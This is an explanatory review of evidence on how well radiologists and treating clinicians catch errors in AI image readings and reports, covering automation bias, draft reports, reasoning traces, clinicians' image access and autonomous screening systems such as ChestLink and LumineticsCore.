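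The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers would have done better on average by leaving its output unchanged. This is only limited evidence against checking, because the AI had learned from the same hospital's X-rays, the cases were mostly mild, many of the disagreements may have been about whether a finding was mild or moderate, and none of the readers was board-certified. The Aachen readers relied too little on a good AI, the opposite of the error in Cologne, where readers too often followed bad suggestions. This may be partly because the Cologne study began with ten correct suggestions, whereas the Aachen study introduced the AI as a "work in progress" that could make mistakes.

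The Aachen study also gives some evidence about where the saved time comes from, which Northwestern's timings don't show. Reporting took 88 seconds per X-ray in free text, 37 on the blank form and 25 on the prefilled one, so most of the saving came from the form, not the AI. Readers' eyes rested on the X-ray for about 4 seconds less with the prefilled form than with the blank one. This difference was not statistically significant, but with eight readers, the study could easily have missed a real reduction. Compared with free text, rapid eye movements across the X-ray fell by about half, from 205 to 97, which suggests a less extensive search.

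Following AI advice often improves a diagnosis. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026), a study of brain MRI reports, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 readings after seeing a language model's suggestion, 104 times to the right answer and 24 times to a wrong one. The model worked from the written findings, not the scan, so the study tests how doctors weigh advice about a diagnosis more than how well they check a description against an image.

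### Draft reports

A draft report is harder to check than a box or a rating because it contains many statements and implies that everything it leaves out is normal. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write draft reports for 20 chest CT scans from the original human reports, then to add one to three errors to half of them, including invented and missing findings. One radiologist and two residents each reported all 20 scans, half from drafts and half from a standard template that describes a normal chest.

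Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in each report that began as a draft and 0.38 in each that began as a template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant difference from the template when they analyzed drafts with and without planted errors separately. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Only about 15 reports began from a draft with planted errors, so the readers could have missed many of those errors without producing a statistically significant difference. The researchers counted all errors in the signed reports, so their results don't show what share of the planted ones remained. The drafts without planted errors were also unusually good, since they were derived from reports that a radiologist had already written. Four of the paper's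 authors work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

Northwestern's study is far larger and took place in ordinary practice. For *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues collected 11,980 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024 that radiologists had reported with an AI draft. They compared these with the same number and mix of chest and other X-rays that the same radiologists had read just before they first used the system. Average documentation time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a 15.5% gain. Some radiologists gained as much as 40%, according to *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025).

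The X-rays were not randomized. Comparing each radiologist with their own earlier work removes differences between fast and slow readers, and a control group without the AI showed no change in speed over the period, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. But the draft was a template that radiologists could select, and if they tended to select it for simpler X-rays, the software would look better than it is.

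The evidence that accuracy held up comes from two sources. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports against the images without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. These raters agreed with one another only moderately, so they could have missed a small change in either direction. The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections a radiologist attaches to a signed report. There were 17 with AI (about 0.14%) and 16 without (about 0.13%). Brady puts the everyday error rate in radiology at 3–5%, so addenda probably capture only a small fraction of errors, and none that the radiologist never noticed.

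The radiologists made about 31 word changes per 100 words of the draft in the median chest report, and about 63 in the median report on other X-rays. This shows that they read and edited the drafts rather than simply signing them. However, much of the editing may have been stylistic, which doesn't require checking the image again.

In the study's last months, the software also screened 97,651 X-rays in the background for unexpected pneumothorax, without alerting anyone. Radiologists' final reports identified 33 pneumothoraces serious enough for a call to the patient's team. The software had flagged 24 of these. In the other 9, its draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, while the radiologist reported one, usually as small or uncertain. Radiologists therefore do find things that the AI leaves out, but those who reported these 9 may never have seen the drafts, which only some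 radiologists could access at the time. The count also excludes any pneumothorax that both missed, because it starts from the radiologists' reports.

Aidoc's results for First Read, released on 30 November 2026, are the most favorable so far. Imaging Technology News reports that specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had involved the software. Their scale was adapted from RADPEER, a scheme radiologists use to grade one another's work. They found discrepancies likely to be clinically important in 2.4% of CT reports with First Read and 4.4% without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

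It is unclear how scans ended up in each group. If Aidoc assigned them at random, the improvement is very probably real. But if radiologists chose when to use the software, or if more careful radiologists adopted it first, the groups' results could have differed even without it. Blinding the reviewers keeps them from favoring the AI but doesn't correct for differences in the scans or the radiologists. Aidoc calls the study preliminary.

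Even a perfect version of these studies wouldn't show how well radiologists catch AI errors. Two hospitals could both have important errors in 24 of every 1,000 signed reports, even if the AI's drafts had 30 errors per 1,000 at the first and 120 at the second. The radiologists would have corrected 6 errors (20%) at the first hospital and 96 (80%) at the second. Removing the images would therefore do little harm at the first hospital and a lot at the second. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to grade both the drafts and the signed reports, and publish how many of the drafts' errors remained. Northwestern has the data for this because its system stores every draft. First Read's lower discrepancy rate could likewise come from the AI detecting what tired radiologists miss, while the radiologists hardly check the AI.

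### What the screen shows

Developers can make an AI's answer easier to check, usually by adding some justification. In November 2024, RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* described an experiment that compared two kinds of justification. The researchers gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each with advice from a simulated AI. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw similar images from past patients.

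| Justification | Physicians correct when the AI was right | Physicians correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar past cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes showing physicians where to look on the image helped when the AI's advice was correct and made little difference when it was wrong. They also led physicians to decide faster, whether or not the AI was right. A box saves time, but when the AI is wrong, it also draws attention to the feature that misled the AI. Physicians shown past cases had to compare images before deciding, which apparently made them slower to agree with the AI but did little to help them catch its errors.

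The figures also allow a rough estimate of when the physicians' checking improves accuracy. With boxes, they rejected or changed correct advice about 7% of the time and reached the right answer about 24% of the time when the advice was wrong. At these rates, if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, physicians who check it are right in about 86% of cases, compared with 90% if they accept everything. Checking improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 23% of cases. This estimate should not guide policy, because it pools radiologists with emergency and internal medicine doctors, and the researchers chose the cases. But it shows how an imperfect check of a good AI can lower accuracy, as seems to have happened in Aachen.

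A newer idea is to show the doctor the AI's reasoning. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a system that examines a whole chest X-ray, then zooms in on one region after another and records its findings in each before writing the report. The doctor can read this record next to the report and see which part of the image supports each statement.

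To test whether the trace helps with checking, the researchers had one radiologist review 100 ARIVE reports with their X-rays, then review them again two weeks later with the traces as well. The radiologist found clinically significant errors in 8 reports without the traces, and in those 8 plus 3 others with them. The median review time rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds per report. At that rate, the trace would add about half an hour per 100 reports, or ten minutes for each additional report found to have an error.

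The radiologist always saw the trace second, so the three extra reports may have come from a second look at the X-ray or the extra 18 seconds rather than from the trace. A fairer test would have shown the trace first for half of the cases. There was also no independent count of how many of the 100 reports contained errors, so the 11 caught could be nearly all of them or a small part. Another result in the same paper suggests they were a small part. When the radiologist graded a different set of 100 ARIVE reports for accuracy, half needed more than minor edits. The two tasks had different criteria, and a report can need edits without containing a significant error, but 50 is far more than the 8 the radiologist caught before seeing the trace.

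Such a trace may not work as a check on the report. The traces fully supported about 96% of the statements in the reports. This makes it easy to follow how the AI arrived at a finding, but a false finding will usually have a matching false step in the trace, so the doctor reads the same mistake twice. The trace is more useful where it disagrees with the report. About 5% of the abnormal or uncertain findings in the traces were left out of the reports, including five mentions of pneumonia. A doctor could spot such an omission from the text alone, but an abnormality that the AI did not detect would be missing from both the trace and the report.

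### Looking before or after the AI's answer

If the trouble begins when the answer arrives before the search, an obvious remedy is to have the doctor look first. Matsumoto and colleagues note that software which shows its marks only after a first reading lets radiologists complete their usual search. The doctor then has an opinion of their own to set against the AI's. (Reading order may matter to jurors too, if a missed diagnosis ends up in court.)

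*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) had radiology residents rate mammograms and then reconsider after seeing the AI's output. When residents changed a rating, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Residents who became more confident for that reason had seen nothing new in the image. Looking at the image first therefore doesn't eliminate automation bias, though it does leave a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's output.

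Many breast screening programs have two readers for each mammogram, and the second can overrule the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. These radiologists were more skeptical of the AI than of a colleague, which is the opposite of what automation bias suggests. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

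Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%). The AI found as many cancers as human first readers but raised more false alarms, and the second readers, though more skeptical of the AI, did not overrule enough of them to make up the difference. The researchers suggest raising the AI's threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious, which would leave the second reader with fewer false alarms to overrule.

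None of these experiments changes only the order while keeping the AI's errors the same, so the case for looking at the image first rests more on reasoning than on data. Matsumoto and colleagues say that earlier research on software used as a second reader has had inconsistent results. Radiologists who complete an independent search before opening the draft also save less time, because the draft spares them the typing but not the looking. Companies that sell draft reports for their speed therefore have a reason to show the draft first, and Northwestern's system has it ready within seconds of the X-ray.

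### The experiment that seems to be missing

All the studies above that tested how well radiologists check AI image readings gave them the images. These studies can show how a box, a draft or a trace changes the way radiologists use an image, but not what happens when they don't have the image. A direct test would have the same doctors check the same kind of AI reports, with known errors, sometimes with the source images and sometimes without. No such experiment appears to have been published.

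The closest research is on report proofreading. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), three radiologists searched 300 reports, all containing errors that experts had already confirmed, without the images or the patient's history. No group checked the same reports with images. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) reviews a similar test of 200 reports with planted errors, in which senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors and other radiologists found 80.0%. These rates are higher than most of those above, but they mainly reflect the kinds of errors used, which included spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups.

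Some researchers deliberately leave out the errors for which the image matters. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026), a hospital in Wenzhou supplied 4,480 reports that radiologists had later modified. The team excluded reports that required another look at the image, those with a revised diagnosis and those in dispute, which left 1,363. These exclusions are sensible for testing a proofreading program, but they remove about 70% of the reports, including those that would show what a doctor loses without the scan.

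The same review of radiology workflow describes a program that detects left-right errors. Its accuracy rose from 97.4% to 98.3% when it could query the image as well as the text. The gain is small because these errors are so often apparent from the wording. This result provides little evidence about omissions and none about doctors.

Until someone runs the experiment, the Cologne results allow a crude estimate of how much access to the image helps. A radiologist given only a wrong BI-RADS rating, with no mammogram or other information, would have had no grounds for rejecting it. With the mammogram, inexperienced radiologists still reached the right rating in about 20% of cases when the AI's rating was wrong, and very experienced ones in about 45%. Those percentages are roughly the benefit of having the image in that experiment for errors that can't be detected from the text, under conditions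 designed to make the readers trust the AI.

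## What treating clinicians gain from seeing the images

Treating clinicians, such as surgeons and emergency doctors, may add something when they look at a scan because they have examined the patient. Most of those who work in hospitals already look at the images. They usually have less practice than radiologists and a worse screen, and even radiologists, who train for years to read images, miss many AI errors.

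### How often they look

*Decoding collaboration obstacles* (Gunzer, Brandi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed neurologists, neurosurgeons and ear, nose and throat specialists at a neuroscience center in Zurich. Of the 59 who answered, 37 said they always review the images themselves and 20 said they usually do. The share who said they always do was highest among neurosurgeons (8 of 9), followed by neurologists (18 of 27) and ear, nose and throat specialists (11 of 23). Only 30% of the neurologists and neurosurgeons replied, and those who care about imaging were probably more likely to respond.

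*Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital* (Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen, 2024) found that 79.4% of 146 clinicians at the 3,400-bed Johannesburg hospital said they review images when they can. Nearly half of them worked in internal medicine. *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports* (Reda, Hashem and colleagues, 2020) found that, of 107 doctors in Jeddah, 66.4% look at the images before reading the report, 27.1% look afterwards and 5.6% don't look at them.

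Some doctors don't read the report. *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) reports a French survey of 1,253 doctors, 9.9% of whom look only at the images of a CT or MRI scan. This is much more common among surgeons (64 of 189 in the paper's table, though its text gives a lower share) than among other doctors (60 of 1,064). The response rate was 7.4%, and most of the invitations went to a Facebook group for residents. *Diagnostic radiology and its future* (Kwee, Almaghrabi and Kwee, 2023) reports a survey of 331 clinicians who had published in two leading medical journals. About 41% said they interpret more than half of their X-rays without a radiologist or a report, compared with 19% for CT and 10% for MRI.

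Doctors reported all of these figures themselves, mostly in large hospitals. *Health Information Exchange Usage in Japan* (2025) instead analyzed the access logs of two networks that share patient records between institutions. Staff opened the list of images more often than the radiology report only in hospitals. In clinics they opened the report more often, and in pharmacies and nursing facilities they opened the images for fewer than 5% of patients or visits. The logs cover all staff, not just doctors, but they suggest that the Zurich and Johannesburg rates don't apply to family doctors.

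Emergency doctors are the most likely to receive an AI draft before a radiologist has signed it, as could happen in Hartford's planned trial. In the French survey, they were more likely than other doctors to treat a trainee radiologist's preliminary report as final, and 88.9% copied the radiologist's conclusion into their notes unchanged. If they handle AI drafts the same way, an error could enter the patient's record before anyone has compared the draft with the scan.

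### What they know that the report's author may not

*Assessing the Necessity and Cost-effectiveness of Radiology Reports for Plain Hand Radiographs* (Al-Zeer, Al Hosni and Tang, 2024) reports only one case in 241 in which a difference between surgeon and radiologist affected treatment. A patient in Vancouver fell on the ice and came to a hand clinic with pain in the hollow at the base of the thumb, which suggests a fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. Scaphoid fractures may not show on a first X-ray, and the radiologist's report did not mention one. The surgeon suspected a fracture anyway, ordered more imaging and removed the splint at a later visit, so the bone was probably intact.

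The surgeon's advantage came from pressing on the wrist. A surgeon with only the report could also have found the tender spot and ordered another scan. Having the X-ray let the surgeon check that spot on the image, which would have mattered more if the report had missed a faint crack. An AI system that receives only the X-ray and the words "wrist pain" has no physical exam finding to indicate which of the eight wrist bones to examine most closely.

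Clinicians who know an operation can get more from the image itself. To replace a torn knee ligament, a surgeon drills tunnels through the bone for the new one, and badly placed tunnels are a leading cause of failure. In *Postoperative Radiographic Reports After Anterior Cruciate Ligament Reconstruction*, Behr, Moussa and colleagues (2026) collected 100 reports, written by 60 radiologists, on X-rays taken soon after this operation. None of the reports assessed the tunnels' position by the accepted anatomical criteria, and 22 did not mention the tunnels. Two knee surgeons reviewed the X-rays and found no obviously misplaced tunnels, but a surgeon with only the reports would not have known that. An AI trained on such reports would probably leave out the assessment of tunnel position too.

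The same applies before an operation, when a surgeon needs to know how a tumor or a fracture lies relative to the planned incision. A correct report may not describe this. However, *Evaluation of radiologists' accuracy and interrater reliability when interpreting CT scans* (2025) found that radiologists struggled with scans taken after hernia repair, and concluded that surgeons who rebuild the abdominal wall have similar difficulty. It recommends that the two groups review complex cases together.

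Radiologists also record findings that surgeons don't mention. In 53 of the Vancouver cases, the surgeon's note and the radiology report differed in ways that didn't affect treatment. The radiologist had recorded something extra in 32 of these and the surgeon in 8, while in the other 13 they described different findings. Most of the radiologists' additions were unrelated to the injury. Surgeons look for the problem they intend to treat, which makes them good at checking that part of a report but less likely to notice an omission elsewhere.

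### How their readings compare with radiologists'

At a community hospital in West Virginia, emergency doctors interpreted X-rays at night and a radiologist read them again in the morning. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) compared the two readings for 16,111 X-rays over three years. The readings differed in 1,044 cases, or 6.5%. The emergency doctor missed something in 695 of these and reported something the radiologist did not see in 262. In the rest, the two doctors disagreed about what a visible abnormality was.

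Most of the differences had no consequences. Twenty patients had to return to the hospital, and only two discrepancies put a patient at serious risk. Both were missed small pneumothoraces, the kind of error an image check is supposed to catch. The emergency doctors did much worse with children aged six or under, agreeing with the radiologist on only 71% of X-rays. Agreement also varies between hospitals, ranging from 52% to 99% in the earlier studies that Tranovich and colleagues review.

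For some questions, treating clinicians read images about as well as radiologists. *Diagnostic performance of chest X-ray for the diagnosis of community acquired pneumonia* compared the two groups on 121 emergency patients. Three physicians decided afterwards which patients had pneumonia. The treating doctors identified 41 of the 58 cases and the radiologists 40. Among the 63 patients without pneumonia, the treating doctors wrongly saw it in 9 and the radiologists in 14. These differences could be due to chance, but knowing the patient's symptoms may have helped the treating doctors. In family practice, *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia* found that general practitioners agreed with the consensus of two radiologists on 84% of chest X-rays, about as often as the two radiologists agreed with each other (85%).

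CT is harder to interpret. *Comparison of tomographic reports by radiologists and non-radiologists in trauma* cites a study by Mattsson and colleagues of 1,522 emergency imaging exams of various kinds, in which radiologists and non-radiologists interpreted about 20% of cases differently. Roughly a third of the differences were clinically significant.

In most of these studies, the clinicians read the images without a report. When they also have an AI interpretation, automation bias may make them miss more errors but probably also reduces false alarms. None of the studies cleanly measures how often treating clinicians usefully correct an interpretation or how often they wrongly override one.

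In *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, emergency doctors logged 28 clinically significant misreads among 18,185 imaging studies, or about 1 in 650. This is the closest thing to a count of corrections, but the rate is far below the usual estimates of radiology error, and the doctors probably did not log every misread. They may also have learned of some misreads from a corrected report or a patient's return rather than from the image.

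### Non-radiologists reading with AI

*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) describes the first large test of AI-written reports with emergency doctors, which took place before Northwestern put its draft-report system into use. Six emergency doctors rated reports on 500 chest X-rays with the images in view. Each X-ray had one report by the AI, one by a hospital radiologist and one by an outside radiologist who had read it remotely overnight. The doctors did not know who or what had written each report. On a five-point scale, the average scores were 3.22 for the AI, 3.34 for the hospital radiologists and 2.74 for the remote ones.

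The emergency doctors rated the AI's reports higher than the remote radiologists' reports, even though they could see the images and the AI had missed more abnormal X-rays. Judged against the hospital radiologists' reports, the AI identified 84.8% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, and the remote radiologists identified 91.5%. The ratings covered wording as well as accuracy, and the doctors seem to have responded to the wording. The ratings for clinically significant errors alone showed no reliable difference between the three sets of reports.

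In the same study, an emergency doctor disagreed with the hospital radiologist's report strongly enough to change the patient's care in about 51 of 1,000 ratings, usually because the doctor thought the radiologist had missed a finding. Nobody checked who was right, so about 5% is a rough upper limit on how often the doctors wrongly disputed a report. More recent work has moved away from emergency doctors as judges. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three chest radiologists compared reports from five AI systems with human reports, using patients who also had a CT scan on the same day.

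Simpler AI, which marks the image instead of writing a report, helps inexperienced readers considerably. *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a Munich study in which three residents from cardiology, gastroenterology and trauma surgery read 563 chest X-rays, first alone and about a year later with AI marks. Their combined readings detected 71% of pneumothoraces without AI and 93% with it, with the same rate of false alarms. Radiology residents detected 98% without AI. The senior radiologists who provided the reference answers had used the AI themselves, which may make it look more accurate than it is, and several of the researchers worked for Siemens.

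The benefit is less clear in practice. At a children's hospital in Leipzig, junior surgeons read limb X-rays at night, and radiologists reviewed them the next day. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, turned on a fracture-detection program every other day. The radiologists corrected 35 of 405 readings (8.6%) made without AI and 15 of 262 (5.7%) made with it. Treatment changed as a result in eight patients without AI and one with it. Both differences could be due to chance. The surgeons were right in 93.9% of cases with AI, about the same as the program alone (95.1%), so there is no sign that their checking improved on it.

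*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a planned multicenter randomized trial of AI fracture detection in Britain, which may provide a larger test. The paper cites estimates that doctors miss a fracture on 3.7% to 8.7% of emergency X-rays, and notes that residents or nurse practitioners often read them first.

### The arithmetic of a second look

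Whether image access helps depends on how many errors the clinician catches and how many correct reports the clinician wrongly disputes. Two formulas give a rough idea:

Extra errors caught = N × e × (1 − t) × v × d

False challenges = N × (1 − e) × v × f

In an invented example, one clinician seldom reads this kind of scan and opens the images for 60% of reports, while another reads such scans every day and always opens the images.

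| Symbol | Meaning | Occasional reader | Practiced reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| e | Share of reports with an error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| t | Share of errors visible in the text | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| v | Chance that the clinician opens the images | 0.6 | 1 |
| d | Chance of spotting an error that only the image shows | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| f | Chance of wrongly disputing a correct report | 0.02 | 0.005 |
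| | **Extra errors caught** | **12** | **32** |
| | **False challenges** | **about 11** | **about 5** |

Of the 1,000 reports the occasional reader receives, 50 contain an error, and 10 of those errors can be detected from the text alone. This clinician opens the images for 24 of the other 40 and spots the error in 12. The clinician also opens the images for 570 of the 950 correct reports and wrongly disputes about 11. The practiced reader catches almost three times as many errors and wrongly disputes fewer than half as many correct reports.

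The 5% error rate is realistic, since it is at the top of Brady's range for radiologists' daily work and close to the share of MAIRA-X reports with a critical error. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026) found discrepancies that would alter treatment in 5.6% of 993 overnight CT and MRI exams. The values for d and f are much less certain. The emergency doctors in West Virginia reported an abnormality that the radiologist didn't see on 1.6% of X-rays, close to the 2% in the table. The Munich residents reported one on about 5% of X-rays when looking only for pneumothorax. If their unaided results for pneumothorax applied to every kind of error, the occasional reader would catch about 17 errors and raise about 27 false challenges.

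Opening the images more often doesn't improve the balance between caught errors and false challenges, because v appears in both formulas. An occasional reader who always looked would catch 20 errors instead of 12 but would also raise 19 false challenges instead of 11. The balance depends on the quality of the reports. If only 1% contained an error, the occasional reader would catch 2 and still raise 12 false challenges. With the other values unchanged, this reader's caught errors outnumber their false challenges only if more than about 4.8% of reports are wrong. For the practiced reader, the threshold is about 0.8%. As AI reports improve, false challenges will therefore outnumber caught errors for occasional readers long before they do for specialists, at least by this count.

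However, a missed pneumothorax can kill, while a false challenge that ends with a phone call to the radiologist takes a few minutes. A false challenge is much worse if the clinician acts on the mistaken reading without asking anyone. In Zurich, 36 of the 59 clinicians said they always or regularly contact the radiologist when they disagree with a report. If no radiologist has read the AI interpretation, the clinician may have nobody to call.

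The formulas also assume that clinicians are equally likely to open the images whether the report is right or wrong. But a clinician who knows the patient can look more often when the report is wrong. For example, a report of clear lungs is worth checking if the patient is struggling to breathe. If the occasional reader opens the images for 80% of the reports with hidden errors and only 40% of the correct ones, they catch 16 errors and raise about 8 false challenges. Clinicians can choose when to look in this way only if the images are always available, since nobody can predict which reports will seem wrong at the bedside.

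The same doctor can be a practiced reader of one kind of scan and an occasional reader of another. Hand surgeons resemble practiced readers when they look at hand X-rays. Al-Zeer and colleagues even argue that routine radiology reports on these X-rays are not worth their cost, which would make the text dispensable. Emergency doctors are probably in between for adult chest and limb X-rays, and closer to occasional readers for small children. For MRI, most doctors outside the relevant specialties are occasional readers at best. In Johannesburg, 88% of clinicians felt confident reading X-rays, 58% CT and 23% MRI. These figures measure confidence rather than accuracy, but their order seems right.

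### What access costs

If opening and studying an X-ray takes a minute, the occasional reader spends 10 hours on 600 X-rays, or 50 minutes for each error caught, while the practiced reader spends about 31 minutes per error. Doctors who have no reports at all feel this burden most. In *Doctors' perspectives on the quality of medical imaging in public hospitals*, a medical officer in South Africa said that the time spent reading an X-ray "can be used to assess another patient", and worried about missing things that a radiologist would see. But many hospital doctors already spend this time, so continued access would not add to their workload.

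Challenges also take up radiologists' time. Of the 21 neuroradiologists in the Zurich survey, 18 said that phone calls from clinicians disturb them during at least half of their reporting. Even useful calls interrupt the reading of other patients' scans.

The screen affects what a clinician can find. In *Knowledge, Utilisation, and Challenges of Medical Doctors*, a survey at another South African hospital, about 70% of doctors opened PACS on a hospital computer and 22% on a phone. A phone can show a large fluid collection or a badly displaced fracture, but the thin line of a small pneumothorax is easier to miss on it, especially in bright light. A doctor who sees nothing wrong on a poor screen may also trust the report more, even though looking added almost no information.

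A simpler alternative is to put a few selected images in the report itself. About 90% of the Zurich clinicians said they would find this useful, at least in complex cases. But in the French survey, 68% of surgeons and 48% of other doctors disagreed that such images save them from opening the full scan. The surgeons are right to be doubtful, because these images have the same limits as the previews in Aidoc's CT alerts.

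Sending images between institutions is harder than sending text. The files are much larger, the receiving clinic needs suitable viewing software, and someone has to check that earlier scans also arrive and belong to the right patient. In the Japanese networks, clinic staff who could open the images still did so less often than they opened the report. A family doctor may need only a link that opens quickly, for the occasional case where the report doesn't fit the patient.

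Having the image also lets clinicians keep working when the AI fails. In Leipzig, disk failures, accidental server shutdowns and firewall problems made the fracture program unavailable on about 16 days of the study. The surgeons read the X-rays without it, which they could not have done if they normally received only the AI's text.

Training may be the largest cost. Of the clinicians in Johannesburg, 90% had received some training in reading X-rays but only 25% in reading MRI scans, and 78% said they would benefit from more. Access to the image archive only makes clinicians more likely to look at the images, while training can help them spot more errors and dispute fewer correct reports. A hospital that opens its MRI archive to every ward without training should therefore expect more false challenges as well as more errors caught.

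## AI readings used without a doctor viewing the image

Giving clinicians the images relies on each of them to catch errors one patient at a time, which they do unevenly. Some AI systems are instead used without anyone viewing the individual image, so safety depends on researchers' earlier tests on many patients whose correct diagnoses experts had established. LumineticsCore is used this way for diabetic eye disease, ChestLink for chest X-rays, and Vara's software for screening mammograms. All three are limited to a much narrower question than a radiology report covers.

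### A referral decision about diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment prevents much of the blindness it causes. LumineticsCore, originally named IDx-DR, lets a family practice test for it without an eye specialist. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of an FDA record, describes the steps. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a specific camera model. The clinic's computer sends them to a data center, where the software first checks whether they are good enough to analyze. If they aren't, the clinic gets an insufficient-quality message instead of a diagnosis.

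If the photographs are of sufficient quality, the doctor gets a result either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months, according to the FDA's 2018 authorization as quoted in Retinal Physician. The device was the first the FDA authorized to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. It is only for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and it checks only for retinopathy that is worse than mild.

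*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports the evidence behind the authorization, which came from 900 people at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took wide-field stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of each retina, and a specialist reading center in Wisconsin graded them. Because this reference standard used better images than the software had, the trial could count a case as missed even if the disease didn't show in the software's photographs. A doctor checking those same photographs could not identify such a miss.

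About 24% of the participants had the disease. The software detected 87.2% of those cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other participants, and 96.1% of all participants had usable photographs. At these rates, 279 of every 1,000 patients with usable photographs would get a referral, 71 of them unnecessarily. The other 721 would wait a year for their next test, and about 30 of them (roughly 1 in 24) would have the disease. The software may detect those cases at the next test, and many patients would otherwise have had no eye exam. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) attributes the gaps in screening to a shortage of specialists, patients who don't attend and doctors who don't refer. It also reports that, according to the manufacturer, more than 1,000 clinics use the system, and that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract.

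Trial results can replace a doctor's check of each AI reading only if the trial's reference standard is correct. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reviews a study in which three specialists graded the same patients' photographs under two sets of criteria. The AI system IDx-DR detected 91% of the cases that needed referral under one set and 68% under the other. Accuracy figures can also leave out patients with poor photographs. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a 2026 study at a diabetes center in Karlsburg, Germany, found lower accuracy when it included missing and unusable images.

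Another drawback of the narrow task is that LumineticsCore has no output for conditions unrelated to diabetes. A photograph of the retina can show such conditions, and an eye specialist looking at it might notice one.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

ChestLink comes from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which the imaging software company Sectra finished buying in April 2026. Sectra's *Oxipit* describes ChestLink as the first product with EU Class IIb certification, a medium-to-high risk category, for autonomous chest X-ray analysis. It has been certified since 2022.

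ChestLink analyzes each adult chest X-ray. If it is highly confident that there are no abnormal findings, it writes and signs the report. All other X-rays go to the radiologist's worklist in order of priority, with suspected findings from a list of 75 marked on the image, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. ChestLink therefore never makes a final diagnosis of disease. If it marks a nodule that isn't there, a radiologist will see the X-ray and can reject the finding. The dangerous error is signing off an abnormal X-ray as normal.

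A hospital can use its own X-rays as well as tests done elsewhere to judge the software. Oxipit, which sells the software, starts by running it on the hospital's archive, which can include a couple of years of X-rays and reports, to estimate how many X-rays it could clear with high certainty. The company gives a range of 15% to 40% of daily reporting. For a test of about 20,000 X-rays at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, Oxipit reports 15–20%, with 99.9% of abnormal X-rays sent to a radiologist. Any test that uses old reports as the answer key will count a result as correct if the radiologist and the AI both missed the same thing. A British comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 reports used this method, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*.

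One of ChestLink's first customers is a clinic where most patients are probably healthy. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that Kaunas City Polyclinic, which takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year, uses the software for preventive checkups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad.

### Clearing normal mammograms

European breast screening programs generally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although the Berlin company Vara estimates that about 97% are normal. On 2 September 2026, Vara announced EU certification for what it calls autonomous triage, in which the AI reports the exams it classifies as clearly normal and no radiologist reads them. The certificate covers only organized population screening, not women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

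At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining exams, according to the press release in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026). Depending on its setup, a program that now uses two radiologists per exam could therefore use only one, even for exams that the AI finds suspicious.

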